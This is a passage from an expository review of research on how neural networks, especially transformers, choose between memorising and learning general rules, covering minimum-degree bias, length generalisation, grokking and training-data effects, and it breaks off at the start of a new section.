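Degree, like sensitivity, is a measure of how simple a function is. If each bit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, any function of the bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The function's degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one product.

Suppose the target is x₁·x₂, but x₂ is 1 in every training example. The function x₁ then fits the training data equally well, and it has degree 1 instead of 2.

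| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁·x₂ | Lower-degree function x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (training) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 (training) | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 (new) | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 (new) | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a network must learn the product x₁x₂, where each variable is 1 or −1, but x₂ is always 1 in the training data. The function x₁ fits that data equally well, but it is wrong whenever x₂ is −1. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, propose that among the functions that fit the training data, networks tend to learn the one with the least weight on products of many variables, which here is x₁. They proved this for three simpler kinds of model and observed it in experiments with encoder transformers. The tendency was weaker in some settings, such as with very large learning rates.

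In a less obvious example, three voters choose between +1 and −1, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

but on the training data, the following function of degree 2 gives the same answers:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

If the first two voters choose −1 and the third chooses +1, the second formula gives +1, although the majority is −1. If all three choose −1, it gives −3, which has the right sign but the wrong size. The network has neither memorized past votes nor learned the majority rule, and its answer on new votes depends on which cases were missing from training.

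Degree and sensitivity are closely related. A function's average sensitivity is the sum, over its products, of each product's squared coefficient times its number of inputs, so x₁·x₂ has a sensitivity of 2 and x₁ has a sensitivity of 1. Hahn and Rofin therefore present their theorem as support for the minimum-degree bias, but it supports only part of that bias. The theorem implies fragility only for solutions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input. It therefore explains a bias against the parity of a long string, but not a preference for x₁ over x₁·x₂.

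The bias is also less clear when inputs can take more than two values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found that several effects weaken it, and they do not settle what else guides transformers. They mention the influence of similar training examples as one possibility, which would fit GPT-2's errors in the missing-square experiment.

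### Steering attention towards the rule

If the architecture favours the wrong solution, changing the architecture might fix the problem. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tries this, comparing two ways of specifying in advance which tokens should interact.

The first is structured initialisation, which chooses the starting weights for queries and keys so that attention begins with the desired pattern. The second is a mask M, a separate table with one adjustable number for each pair of positions:

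attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

Here QKᵀ/√d is the usual comparison of queries with keys, softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and σ maps each entry m of the mask M to a value between 0 and 1. The mask multiplies each weight by σ(m) before softmax rescales them. An entry of 3 keeps 95% of the weight, and an entry of −5 keeps less than 1%.

The table gives average accuracy on the withheld cases. Both methods of structured initialisation started with nearly the same attention patterns as the mask.

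| Task | Ordinary transformer | Structured initialisation (two methods) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂, without (−1, −1) in training | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three, first two never both −1 | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |
| Sum of 15 products of three neighbouring inputs | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |

In the first task, the formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 matches the target on every training example but gives −3 for the example left out of training, where the right answer is 1. The ordinary transformer always got that example wrong.

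Structured initialisation did little because training fitted the queries and keys to the familiar examples and erased the initial pattern. The mask is separate from the queries and keys and kept its pattern. Masks that started with random or uniform entries gave no consistent benefit, so the improvement came from the pattern, not the extra parameters. On a fourth task, the mask reduced the error on withheld cases from 15.0 to 5.4.

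The mask also helped with addition, where it linked digits in matching columns. After training on 0.4% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, a transformer with the mask added 60% of the remaining pairs correctly, compared with 1% for an ordinary transformer.

These results show that ordinary attention can support the right rule and that a small intervention is enough for training to find it. They don't show that a network can discover the rule unaided, because the researchers designed each mask from the known solution. For the majority task, they chose a pattern that suppresses the pairwise products the lower-degree solution requires. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of knowledge about the solution is harder to obtain for language.

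### From short inputs to long ones

Length generalisation means solving longer problems than any in the training data. It is a demanding out-of-distribution test, but a model that has learned a structural rule should pass it. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found that transformers pass on some tasks and fail on others, and tried to predict which.

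Counting is one task that extends. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The procedure it needs is short:

1. Find the start and end numbers in the prompt.
2. If nothing has been written yet, write the start number.
3. If the last number written is the end number, stop.
4. Otherwise, write the number after the last one.

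None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. However, transformers trained on the usual form of parity don't generalize to longer sequences. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel, so it can't update a running result bit by bit unless it outputs the intermediate results.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to inputs longer than those in training if three conditions hold. One set of weights must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the solution must be a short program in RASP-L, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them. RASP-L is a small programming language without loops, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Its main operations are changes to single tokens and an attention-like step that selects earlier tokens.

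The conjecture agreed with their results on a range of tasks. They also used it to make hard tasks easier, changing the format of the input and the written steps so that a short program existed for parity and for addition. Transformers trained from scratch then extended both tasks to longer inputs. In one simple case, the conjecture correctly predicted what transformers would do on new inputs, while the minimum-degree account did not.

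Its weak point is the second condition, because the researchers counted a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it, and a cleverer programmer might have found one. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues addressed this with a theory based on C-RASP, a related language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. They proved that if a task has such a program, an idealised learner trained on long enough inputs will also solve it on longer ones. Majority has such a program, which compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s, and parity provably has none. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best solution by a fixed standard, which real training may not do.

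Transformers can also fail on long inputs because of how they encode position. Attention by itself doesn't register the order of tokens, so most transformers add a position encoding to each token's vector. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training input are never trained. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing many short sequences into one long context, so that every position appeared in training. Other encodings represent the distance between tokens. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that several popular encodings extended poorly to longer inputs, and that decoder transformers with no position encoding did better overall. Failure at new lengths is therefore weak evidence that a transformer hasn't learned a rule, unless the evaluator has checked that it can represent the new positions.

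### Keeping a running total

Longer inputs may matter less if the training data already cover every length a model will meet. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much data a network needs in that case. The main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. This is an example of state tracking, since a network can solve it by updating a running total.

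They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and a dense state-space model, a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new lists of the same lengths as those in training. The table shows how many examples each network needed for parity when training provided only the final answer.

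| Network | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits | Up to 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

Intermediate results helped the transformer greatly, but only in a suitable format. With m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, it needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the running totals after reading the whole list, compared with about 2 million when it had to give each total as soon as it read the number. The recurrent networks did best when they gave each total immediately. In that format, the LSTM needed 80 examples and the state-space model needed 10.

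Recurrent networks did not always have the advantage. When they had to write the totals after the list, the LSTM needed 68,100 examples for the same task and the state-space model did not learn it. With m = 100 and lists of up to 30, the transformer needed 19,100 examples and the LSTM 28,500, each in its best format.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then asked whether learning one length helps with another. They added up the examples that separate networks needed to learn each length n on its own, and divided by the number that one network needed to learn all of them together:

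sharing factor = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

A value well above 1 means the lengths share a solution. The table shows the values for m = 5 and lists of up to ten numbers.

| Network | Final answer only | Totals after the list | Total at each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| LSTM | 21.09 | 1.03 | 4.10 |
| Dense state-space model | 35.13 | 1.11 | 9.83 |

In one case, a single transformer trained on all the lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate transformers, one for each length, needed combined. The researchers conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length and that these solutions interfere with one another. They inferred this from the amounts of data needed and did not look for the separate solutions inside the networks.

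Tests on lists twice as long as any in training support their conclusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no transformer scored above 0.04, while LSTMs that gave a running total at each number scored 1.00 for every m up to 15. The transformers failed even when they wrote out steps, so keeping each step simple is not enough. This is probably because the model must find the next number to add by its position after the list has ended, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' counting task it needs only the last number it wrote. A transformer can therefore be perfect on every length in its training data by using a separate heuristic for each length.

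### What recurrent and relational designs cost

A recurrent network has to carry all the information it will need later in a single state. This favors learning one update and applying it at every step. Similarly, a short context led one network to calculate forces instead of fitting ellipses.

The same restriction limits how much the network can store, which is probably why recurrent networks did badly when they had to write the totals after the list. It also makes training slow, because each state depends on the previous one, so the computer can't process all positions at once. Recurrence doesn't favour rules in general either, since LSTMs failed on the parity of four bits among 40.

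Relational designs instead build in comparison between tokens. In the Abstractor, which Awni Altabaa and colleagues introduced in 2023, attention compares the tokens as usual but passes on learned vectors, called symbols, that do not depend on what the tokens are. Later layers receive the relations between tokens without their content, so it is harder for the model to rely on particular words. The researchers reported that the Abstractor needed much less data than an ordinary transformer on tasks that depend only on relations, such as sorting. Most language tasks also depend on content, so a model needs ordinary attention alongside the relational module.

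Built-in structure helps most when the designer already knows the task's structure. The tree-shaped network that formed questions hierarchically needed the correct parse of every sentence, just as Ma and colleagues' masks needed the right pattern of interactions. For a broad task such as predicting text, nobody can supply the structure of every problem in advance.

### Small networks and large models

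Nearly all the experiments in this section used small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers had at most six layers, and the state-tracking transformers had six layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect their findings to hold if the models change slightly, and suggest that the findings may help explain why language models struggle with long contexts. They did not test a pretrained language model, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

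Hahn and Rofin's theorem is the most likely to apply to large models, because it requires only that a model's vectors have many more dimensions than the model has layers. Llama 7B easily meets this condition, with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers. But the theorem describes the limit of very long inputs and doesn't give the length at which a model of that size should begin to fail.

Pretraining may also supply structure that the architecture lacks. The symbol abstraction heads in the larger Llama 3 model do much the same job as the Abstractor, although nobody built them in.

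## How training data and training time decide between the two

Whether training produces such structure depends on what the training sequences contain and when training stops. The clearest experiments on both use Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. Two numbers describe a chain with two tokens, A and B: the probability that B follows A and the probability that A follows B.

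### From single tokens to pairs

If every training sequence comes from a different chain with randomly chosen probabilities, the network has to estimate those probabilities from the context. Storing them in the weights would not help, because the next sequence will have new ones.

Take the context A B A B A. The simplest method is to count tokens. B makes up two of the five, so its probability is 0.4. A better method is to count what followed the current token earlier on. A has had a successor twice, and both times it was B, which gives B a probability of 1. Two cases are thin evidence, though, and the ideal predictor hedges. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, its estimate is

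P(b | a) = (count(a b) + 1) / (count(a) + k)

where count(a) is the number of times a has had a successor and k is the number of different tokens. For B after A, this gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three tokens. At first, the networks gave every token the same probability. They soon learned to count single tokens. Their error then barely changed for a long time before dropping suddenly to near that of the ideal predictor. By the end, their attention followed the pattern of an induction head, except that it averaged over all earlier occurrences of the current token. Like an ordinary induction head, they followed a rule, but theirs was based on pair counts. One-layer transformers only learned to count single tokens. When the next token depended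 on the previous two, larger networks learned to count single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

Counting single tokens seems to have slowed the networks in learning to count pairs. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains for which predictions from single-token counts were no better than guessing. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

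The likely reason is that the two steps of an induction head, looking back in the first layer and matching in the second, depend on each other. In a simplified model that the researchers could analyse exactly, the first update pushes the second layer towards matching but doesn't yet push the first layer towards looking back. While the second layer is still untrained, the first layer shifts towards looking at the current token, which amounts to counting single tokens.

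### Few chains or many

Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every sequence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, instead fixed a set of K chains before training and drew every sequence from one of them. The network can then store all K chains in its weights, use the context to recognise which chain it is reading, and look up the probabilities. Recognising a chain takes fewer tokens than estimating its probabilities, but it only works for chains in the set. The researchers also tested the networks on new chains, because new sequences from the old chains would not show whether a network was recognising the chain or estimating its probabilities.

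| Training chains (K) | What the network learns after counting single tokens |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognises stored chains and never counts pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts pairs, then switches to recognising stored chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Counts pairs and continues to do so |

The lower threshold comes from a race between the pair-counting circuit and the memorising circuit. The pair-counting circuit takes about the same time to form whatever K is, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Once one circuit predicts better, the network relies on it more, and the other receives a weaker training signal. With K at 94, the pair-counting circuit formed early with some random seeds, but with others it had still not formed after 50,000 steps.

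Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. Slowing the pair-counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention didn't change the architecture, so the lower threshold can't simply be a limit on what the network can compute.

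The upper threshold does appear to be such a limit, because the network can store and retrieve only so many chains. Below it, the time before pair counting gives way to memorising grows roughly as

(7,000 − K)^(−2)

so halving the distance to the threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and another estimate, from the share of chains that the networks memorised, gives about 5,000. Both thresholds apply to a small network with ten possible tokens, and a language model would have different ones.

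### Abilities that fade

Aaditya Singh and colleagues had already seen generalisation disappear in 2023 in transformers trained to label images. The examples in each prompt included the correct label, but every image class also kept the same label throughout training, so the transformers could memorise the labels instead. They first learned to read the label from the prompt, then lost this ability as they came to rely on labels memorised in their weights. Training error fell the whole time. Penalising large weights seemed to make the ability last longer.

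Training longer therefore doesn't always lead to the more general solution. It is worth testing a network after more training, because hierarchical generalisation on English questions appeared late, but also worth keeping the earlier checkpoints, because these results show that a network can lose an ability it had. An evaluator who tests only the final network could wrongly conclude that it never had that ability.

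### When every source is new

If no source repeats, a network can learn only what the sources have in common. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with an ideal predictor that knows how the sources are generated but not the probabilities behind the current sequence.

In their hardest task, each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of values. The first value had two possibilities and the second had eight, and each followed its own Markov chain. The assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out each time which tokens belonged together. The table gives the extra error after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knows the exact probabilities.

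| Predictor | Extra error (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Ideal predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Ideal predictor that knows about the pairs | 0.038 |

The small transformers did about as well as if the tokens had no inner structure, and the larger ones nearly matched the ideal predictor. The larger ones were also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and data. In simpler tasks, where the assignment stayed the same in every sequence, two layers were enough to come close to the ideal.

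Feder and Urbanke then took networks trained with a fixed assignment of 64 tokens to pairs and tested them with the tokens shuffled, giving no signal of the change. For one version of the test, they calculated that an ideal predictor would keep an extra error of 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra error was 2.309 bits and the ideal predictor's was 2.299. The transformer thus failed almost exactly as its training data justified. A failure after a change of symbols can mean that a network has learned its task very well, including that the symbols never change.

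### Varied distances and the positional shortcut

Variety also matters when the sources are simple. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task in which a trigger token occurs twice and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. With T as the trigger and dots for irrelevant tokens, a training sequence might be

· · T o · · T

and the answer is "o". An induction head finds it by matching the two triggers. But every training sequence has equally many irrelevant tokens before each trigger, so the answer is always in the middle, here in position 4 of 7. A network can get every training sequence right by copying the middle token. It would then fail on "· T o · · · T", where the answer is in position 3.

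Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied the distances are. If qₗ is the share of training sequences with ℓ irrelevant tokens before each trigger, the relevant quantity is

R = max(qₗ / ℓ) / Σ(qₗ / ℓ)

The shortcut needs a separate link for each length, such as "from position 7, look at position 4", and the numerator of R measures the strongest of these links. Matching the trigger works at every length, so every sequence strengthens it, and the denominator adds up the sequences' contributions. A small R therefore favours the induction head.

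If all the sequences have the same length, R is 1. It falls to 0.14 when ℓ takes ten equally common values from 10 to 19, and to 0.10 when the ten values run from 100 to 109. With more different triggers, each gets a smaller share of the training signal for matching, so the data must be more varied and R must be smaller.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each of its weight matrices. The researchers gave each position the identity of the previous token, which is half of what an induction head has to learn. They report a similar change from shortcut to induction head in experiments with ordinary training, so the principle probably holds more widely than the exact formula.

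### Rules from weights, similarity from context

Data also affect how a network generalises from the examples in a prompt. Suppose that a red circle and a red square are both "dax", a blue circle is "wif", and the network must label a blue square. Colour alone explains all three examples, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule answers "wif". A learner that compares the blue square with each example has no reason to prefer either label, because the blue square is as similar to the red square (a "dax") as it is to the blue circle (a "wif"). Psychologists call the second approach exemplar-based generalisation.

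Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that small transformers generalised by rule from information in their weights but by similarity from information in the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* reports that transformers pretrained on ordinary language generalised largely by rule from the prompt too, and that larger models did so more. The researchers suggest that language itself is responsible, because it contains many rules that depend on only a few features. Small transformers responded similarly to artificial data with such rules, which makes the explanation more credible, although language models differ from small networks in many other ways.

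Models don't always generalise better from fine-tuning than from the prompt. In the reversal curse, they could reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one learned through fine-tuning. If a model fails to generalise from examples in the prompt, an evaluator should therefore also try fine-tuning it on them, and if it fails after fine-tuning, the evaluator should try putting them in the prompt.

### Why grokking is delayed

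In the experiments with between 94 and 7,000 chains, the models ended up memorising, whereas a network that groks ends up using the rule. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, two circuits compete in such a network. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly. The other computes the answer and forms slowly, but it needs smaller weights to give an equally confident answer.

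The size of the weights matters because of weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks all the weights. In effect, it adds a penalty to the error:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network fits its training data, the prediction error is small, and most of what it can still gain comes from reducing the penalty. Training then gradually shifts the work to the cheaper circuit, and accuracy on unseen inputs rises.

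The amount of data determines which circuit needs less squared weight. Suppose that the general circuit needs 50 units however many examples there are, and that memorising needs 1 unit for every ten examples. With 300 examples, memorising needs only 30 units, so training does not favour a switch to the general circuit. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs 100 units, so training favours the general circuit. The account therefore predicts a critical size for the training set. The researchers confirmed that a network that had already grokked lost its accuracy on unseen inputs when they continued training it on a set below that size, an effect they call ungrokking.

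Accuracy on unseen inputs jumps more suddenly than the network itself changes. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for modular addition grew steadily while this accuracy was still poor. The jump came later, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Flat test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped learning a rule.

In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a small network without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain every case. They attributed the delay to the network switching late from using its initial features to learning new ones. The same kind of competition between circuits may explain why transformers adopt the hierarchical rule for questions so late, but the best evidence on the efficiency of each circuit comes from arithmetic.

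The two late outcomes are compatible because in both, training eventually reached the solution with the lower total loss. When the context is short, recognising a stored chain predicts better than counting pairs, so memorising lowers the loss if the network has enough capacity. In modular addition, both circuits can fit the training data, but the rule does so with smaller weights, which gives it the lower total loss.

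### Following the competition in a few numbers

Theories of this competition are hard to test because a transformer has so many weights. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show that a handful of numbers can describe the competition for some tasks. Each number measures how strongly part of the network performs a simple action, such as comparing a token with itself, recalling the token's usual partner or looking one position back. Recalling a partner uses information stored in the weights. An induction head combines looking back with comparing tokens.

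The tasks require the network to predict a token from short blocks of tokens in the context, for example by completing a pair that appeared earlier or following a chain of pairs. The simplification is possible because renaming the tokens consistently leaves the task unchanged, so nothing in the task leads training to treat one token differently from another. Musat and colleagues prove that if a network's weights can be described by these few numbers at the start of training, they can be described that way throughout.

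Their analysis shows how the statistics of the data determine whether a network learns an in-weights or an in-context solution. When several in-context circuits could do the task, the starting weights determine which one the network learns, and the boundaries between the outcomes are sharp. This could explain why networks with different random seeds learned opposite rules for English questions. However, the proof applies only to networks that start in this simplified form. In experiments, the researchers observed other networks moving towards this form, but they did not prove that this always happens.

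### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

A language model has to generalise and memorise at once. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, while "went" has to be stored. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, devised a task simple enough to solve exactly. Each input x is a list of random numbers. A share 1 − ε of the training examples get their label from a rule,

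y = sign(w · x)

where w is a fixed list of weights, and the rest get a label of +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The learner doesn't know which labels are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels.

A learner cannot distinguish the random labels from errors in the data. Ignoring them would improve its score on an ordinary test but lower it on this one, which measures whether it has memorized them.

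A linear classifier can't do both, because a single list of weights has to serve the rule and the exceptions. A kernel method, which labels an input by comparing it with every training example, has more room. One of the simplest suitable measures of similarity is

K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With inputs of 10,000 numbers, two unrelated inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The term aρ combines weak evidence from all the examples and carries the rule. The term bρ² is large only when the learner meets the same input again, so it can store an exception with little effect on anything else.

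The balance between the two terms matters. In one test where 10% of the labels were random, a kernel derived from ReLU, a standard activation function in neural networks, could recall nearly all the random labels and still apply the rule well. A kernel derived from another activation function could not do both, even with extra capacity.

The theory doesn't cover transformers, but in an experiment with images, Farné and colleagues found that deeper networks, which learn their own features, largely avoided the conflict between learning the rule and memorizing the facts. Perfect recall of exceptions is therefore not evidence that a model has failed to learn the rule. Someone who says "went" may also know the regular past-tense rule, but testing that requires a new verb.

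### Why larger models keep rare skills

Size also affects which rules a network learns in the first place. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks on a mixture of 32 simple tasks, some much rarer than others. They prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

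Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's features. It learns the rare task's first feature only if it has room for a fifth.

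The experiments also showed how this happens during training. When a small network trains on examples of the rare task, it learns a little, but updates for the common tasks erase that progress before the next rare examples arrive. A larger network has already fitted the common tasks well, so their updates are weaker and its progress on the rare task accumulates. When the researchers grouped the rare examples into occasional large batches without changing their total number, performance dropped far more in small networks than in large ones.

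Huang and colleagues pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. The models had to compare tokens according to a hidden order and do modular addition with arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. Only the larger models learned the versions that appeared less often in the text. Only larger models trained on modular addition often enough grokked it, meaning they learned to add pairs that were not in the training data.

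In these experiments, larger models remembered examples for longer, which gave them time to learn what the examples had in common. The researchers don't claim that this fully explains the advantage of size, and they tested only two invented tasks in language models. They also note that showing a small model the task more often may be cheaper than training a larger one. If that works, the small model failed because it hadn't seen the task often enough, not because it couldn't represent the rule.

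### Training on many small grammars

If the training data decide what a network learns, better data should help it learn rules. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed the need for better data in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network translates into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When the researchers split the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks got over 99% of the new commands right. But when the training set contained "jump" only by itself and other verbs in every kind of command, the best network got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

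Their remedy, published in 2023, was meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each problem used a different artificial grammar, with a few examples in the prompt and new commands to interpret. Because the words changed meaning from one problem to the next, storing their meanings in the weights was useless, but the way to work out a word's meaning from examples and combine it with others stayed the same.

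With meta-learning, a transformer made errors on less than 1% of SCAN commands that used a familiar word in new combinations, but it still failed completely on commands that required longer outputs than any in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas later found similar limits on how often such a model could repeat a word. Meta-learning thus taught the network the kinds of generalisation that its training problems required. Someone also has to design those problems, which is much easier for a small command language than for English.

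### Pretraining on brackets

A less specific approach is to train a language model on a formal language before it sees any ordinary text. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all correctly nested brackets. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")", however far back the "(" appeared. Predicting it requires tracking which brackets are still open, and a table of neighbouring tokens can't do that.

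In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues found that briefly training transformers on a formal language first helped them learn English, provided that the formal language had nested dependencies like those of natural language. A model with a billion parameters reached the same error on ordinary text with a third fewer training tokens in total than a model without this training, and did better on tests of grammar. Attention heads that formed during the formal-language training remained important for grammar afterwards, which suggests that the model reused the same mechanism for English.

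Gibson and colleagues offer a possible reason for such gains. In their simplified transformer, weak statistical patterns that had little to do with the final solution happened to move the network towards forming an induction head, and artificial data might help a language model in a similar way. The main limit of the 2025 result is that the model read only about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Current models read trillions, and an early advantage may matter much less after so much data. Lower error on English is also only indirect evidence that the model learned a rule.

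### Tuning on arbitrary labels

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried to make language models rely more on the examples in their prompts. A prompt for classifying film reviews usually labels its examples "positive" and "negative", so a model can rely on what it has already learned about these words and ignore the examples. In symbol tuning, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, such as "foo" and "bar", and fine-tuned language models on the result. The model could then learn what a label meant only from the examples.

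The tuned models were better at new tasks with unclear instructions and at inferring simple procedures for transforming lists. They were also better at following examples with swapped labels, where "positive" marks the bad reviews, an ability that earlier instruction tuning had weakened. Training on labels like "foo", which have no established meaning, thus carried over to a harder case in which the models had to override the usual meaning of "positive".

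Symbol tuning, though, only trains a model to infer a symbol's meaning from labelled examples. A redefinition such as "π is 462" states the meaning without giving examples of its use. A model could become good at inferring meanings from examples and still fail to apply a stated redefinition.

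## Whether inductive bias explains the failures

Symbol tuning made models better at following swapped labels by changing their training data, without changing the transformer architecture. This weakens the case for blaming the architecture when a model ignores a redefinition or loses track of a conceptual invariant. Some inductive bias must be involved, but the term covers the objective, the optimiser and the data as well as the architecture. Some failures may also come from unclear questions or simple mistakes.

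### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show why some inductive bias must matter. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Every string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the network prompts that break the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it still made the numbers match, in this case by adding two b's.

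The training loss can't decide this. Up to a constant, it measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Strings that begin with abaa have p(x) = 0, so the model's handling of them does not affect the loss. Its behavior on these strings is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. The trained network still produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds, while an untrained network never did. Two further models, one given extra training on helpful examples and the other on misleading examples, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts.

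Redefinitions have a small but nonzero probability in ordinary text. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for small probabilities. For one family of artificial data, a model can match the training distribution arbitrarily closely and still fail to learn from examples in a long prompt. As a rough illustration, if one token in ten million depends on a redefinition and a model gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99%, its loss on that token rises by ln 99, or about 4.6, but its average loss rises by less than 0.0000005.

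So something besides the loss determines the behaviour, but the argument doesn't establish what it is. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, the three models differed because of extra training data. Transformers also differ greatly on redefinition. With swapped operators, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran nearly all of the short C* programs correctly, while Llama 3.3 ran almost none. To attribute the failures to the architecture, researchers would have to show that another design does better after the same training. They have made that comparison for parity and running totals, where the transformer's bias toward low sensitivity matters, but not in the redefinition studies above.

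### The pull of probable text

*Embers of Autoregression* attributes the failures to the training task. If a model's abilities all came from predicting text, it should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. It should also do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. GPT-4's results fit both predictions. The probability of the input also had an effect, though a weaker one.

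| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Encoding a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

Bayes' rule makes the effect of the answer less mysterious:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

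A perfect decoder gives every wrong sentence a first factor of 0, so the second factor, how common the sentence is in text, makes no difference. If an unsure decoder gives the right sentence a first factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, the wrong sentence scores 10 and the right one 0.9. GPT-4 made an error of this kind when it counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

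This account fits redefinition well, since a model that is uncertain whether to apply a new meaning will lean towards the usual answer. It also fits the vision-language models whose estimates of object sizes drifted towards the usual ones.

Training a model to reason weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. They suggest that the same effect may act on each step of the chain of thought, since the steps are also generated text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the pattern as holding across a range of models and tasks. However, o1-preview is now two years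 old, and newer models may show less of the effect.

### Rare tasks and unclear questions

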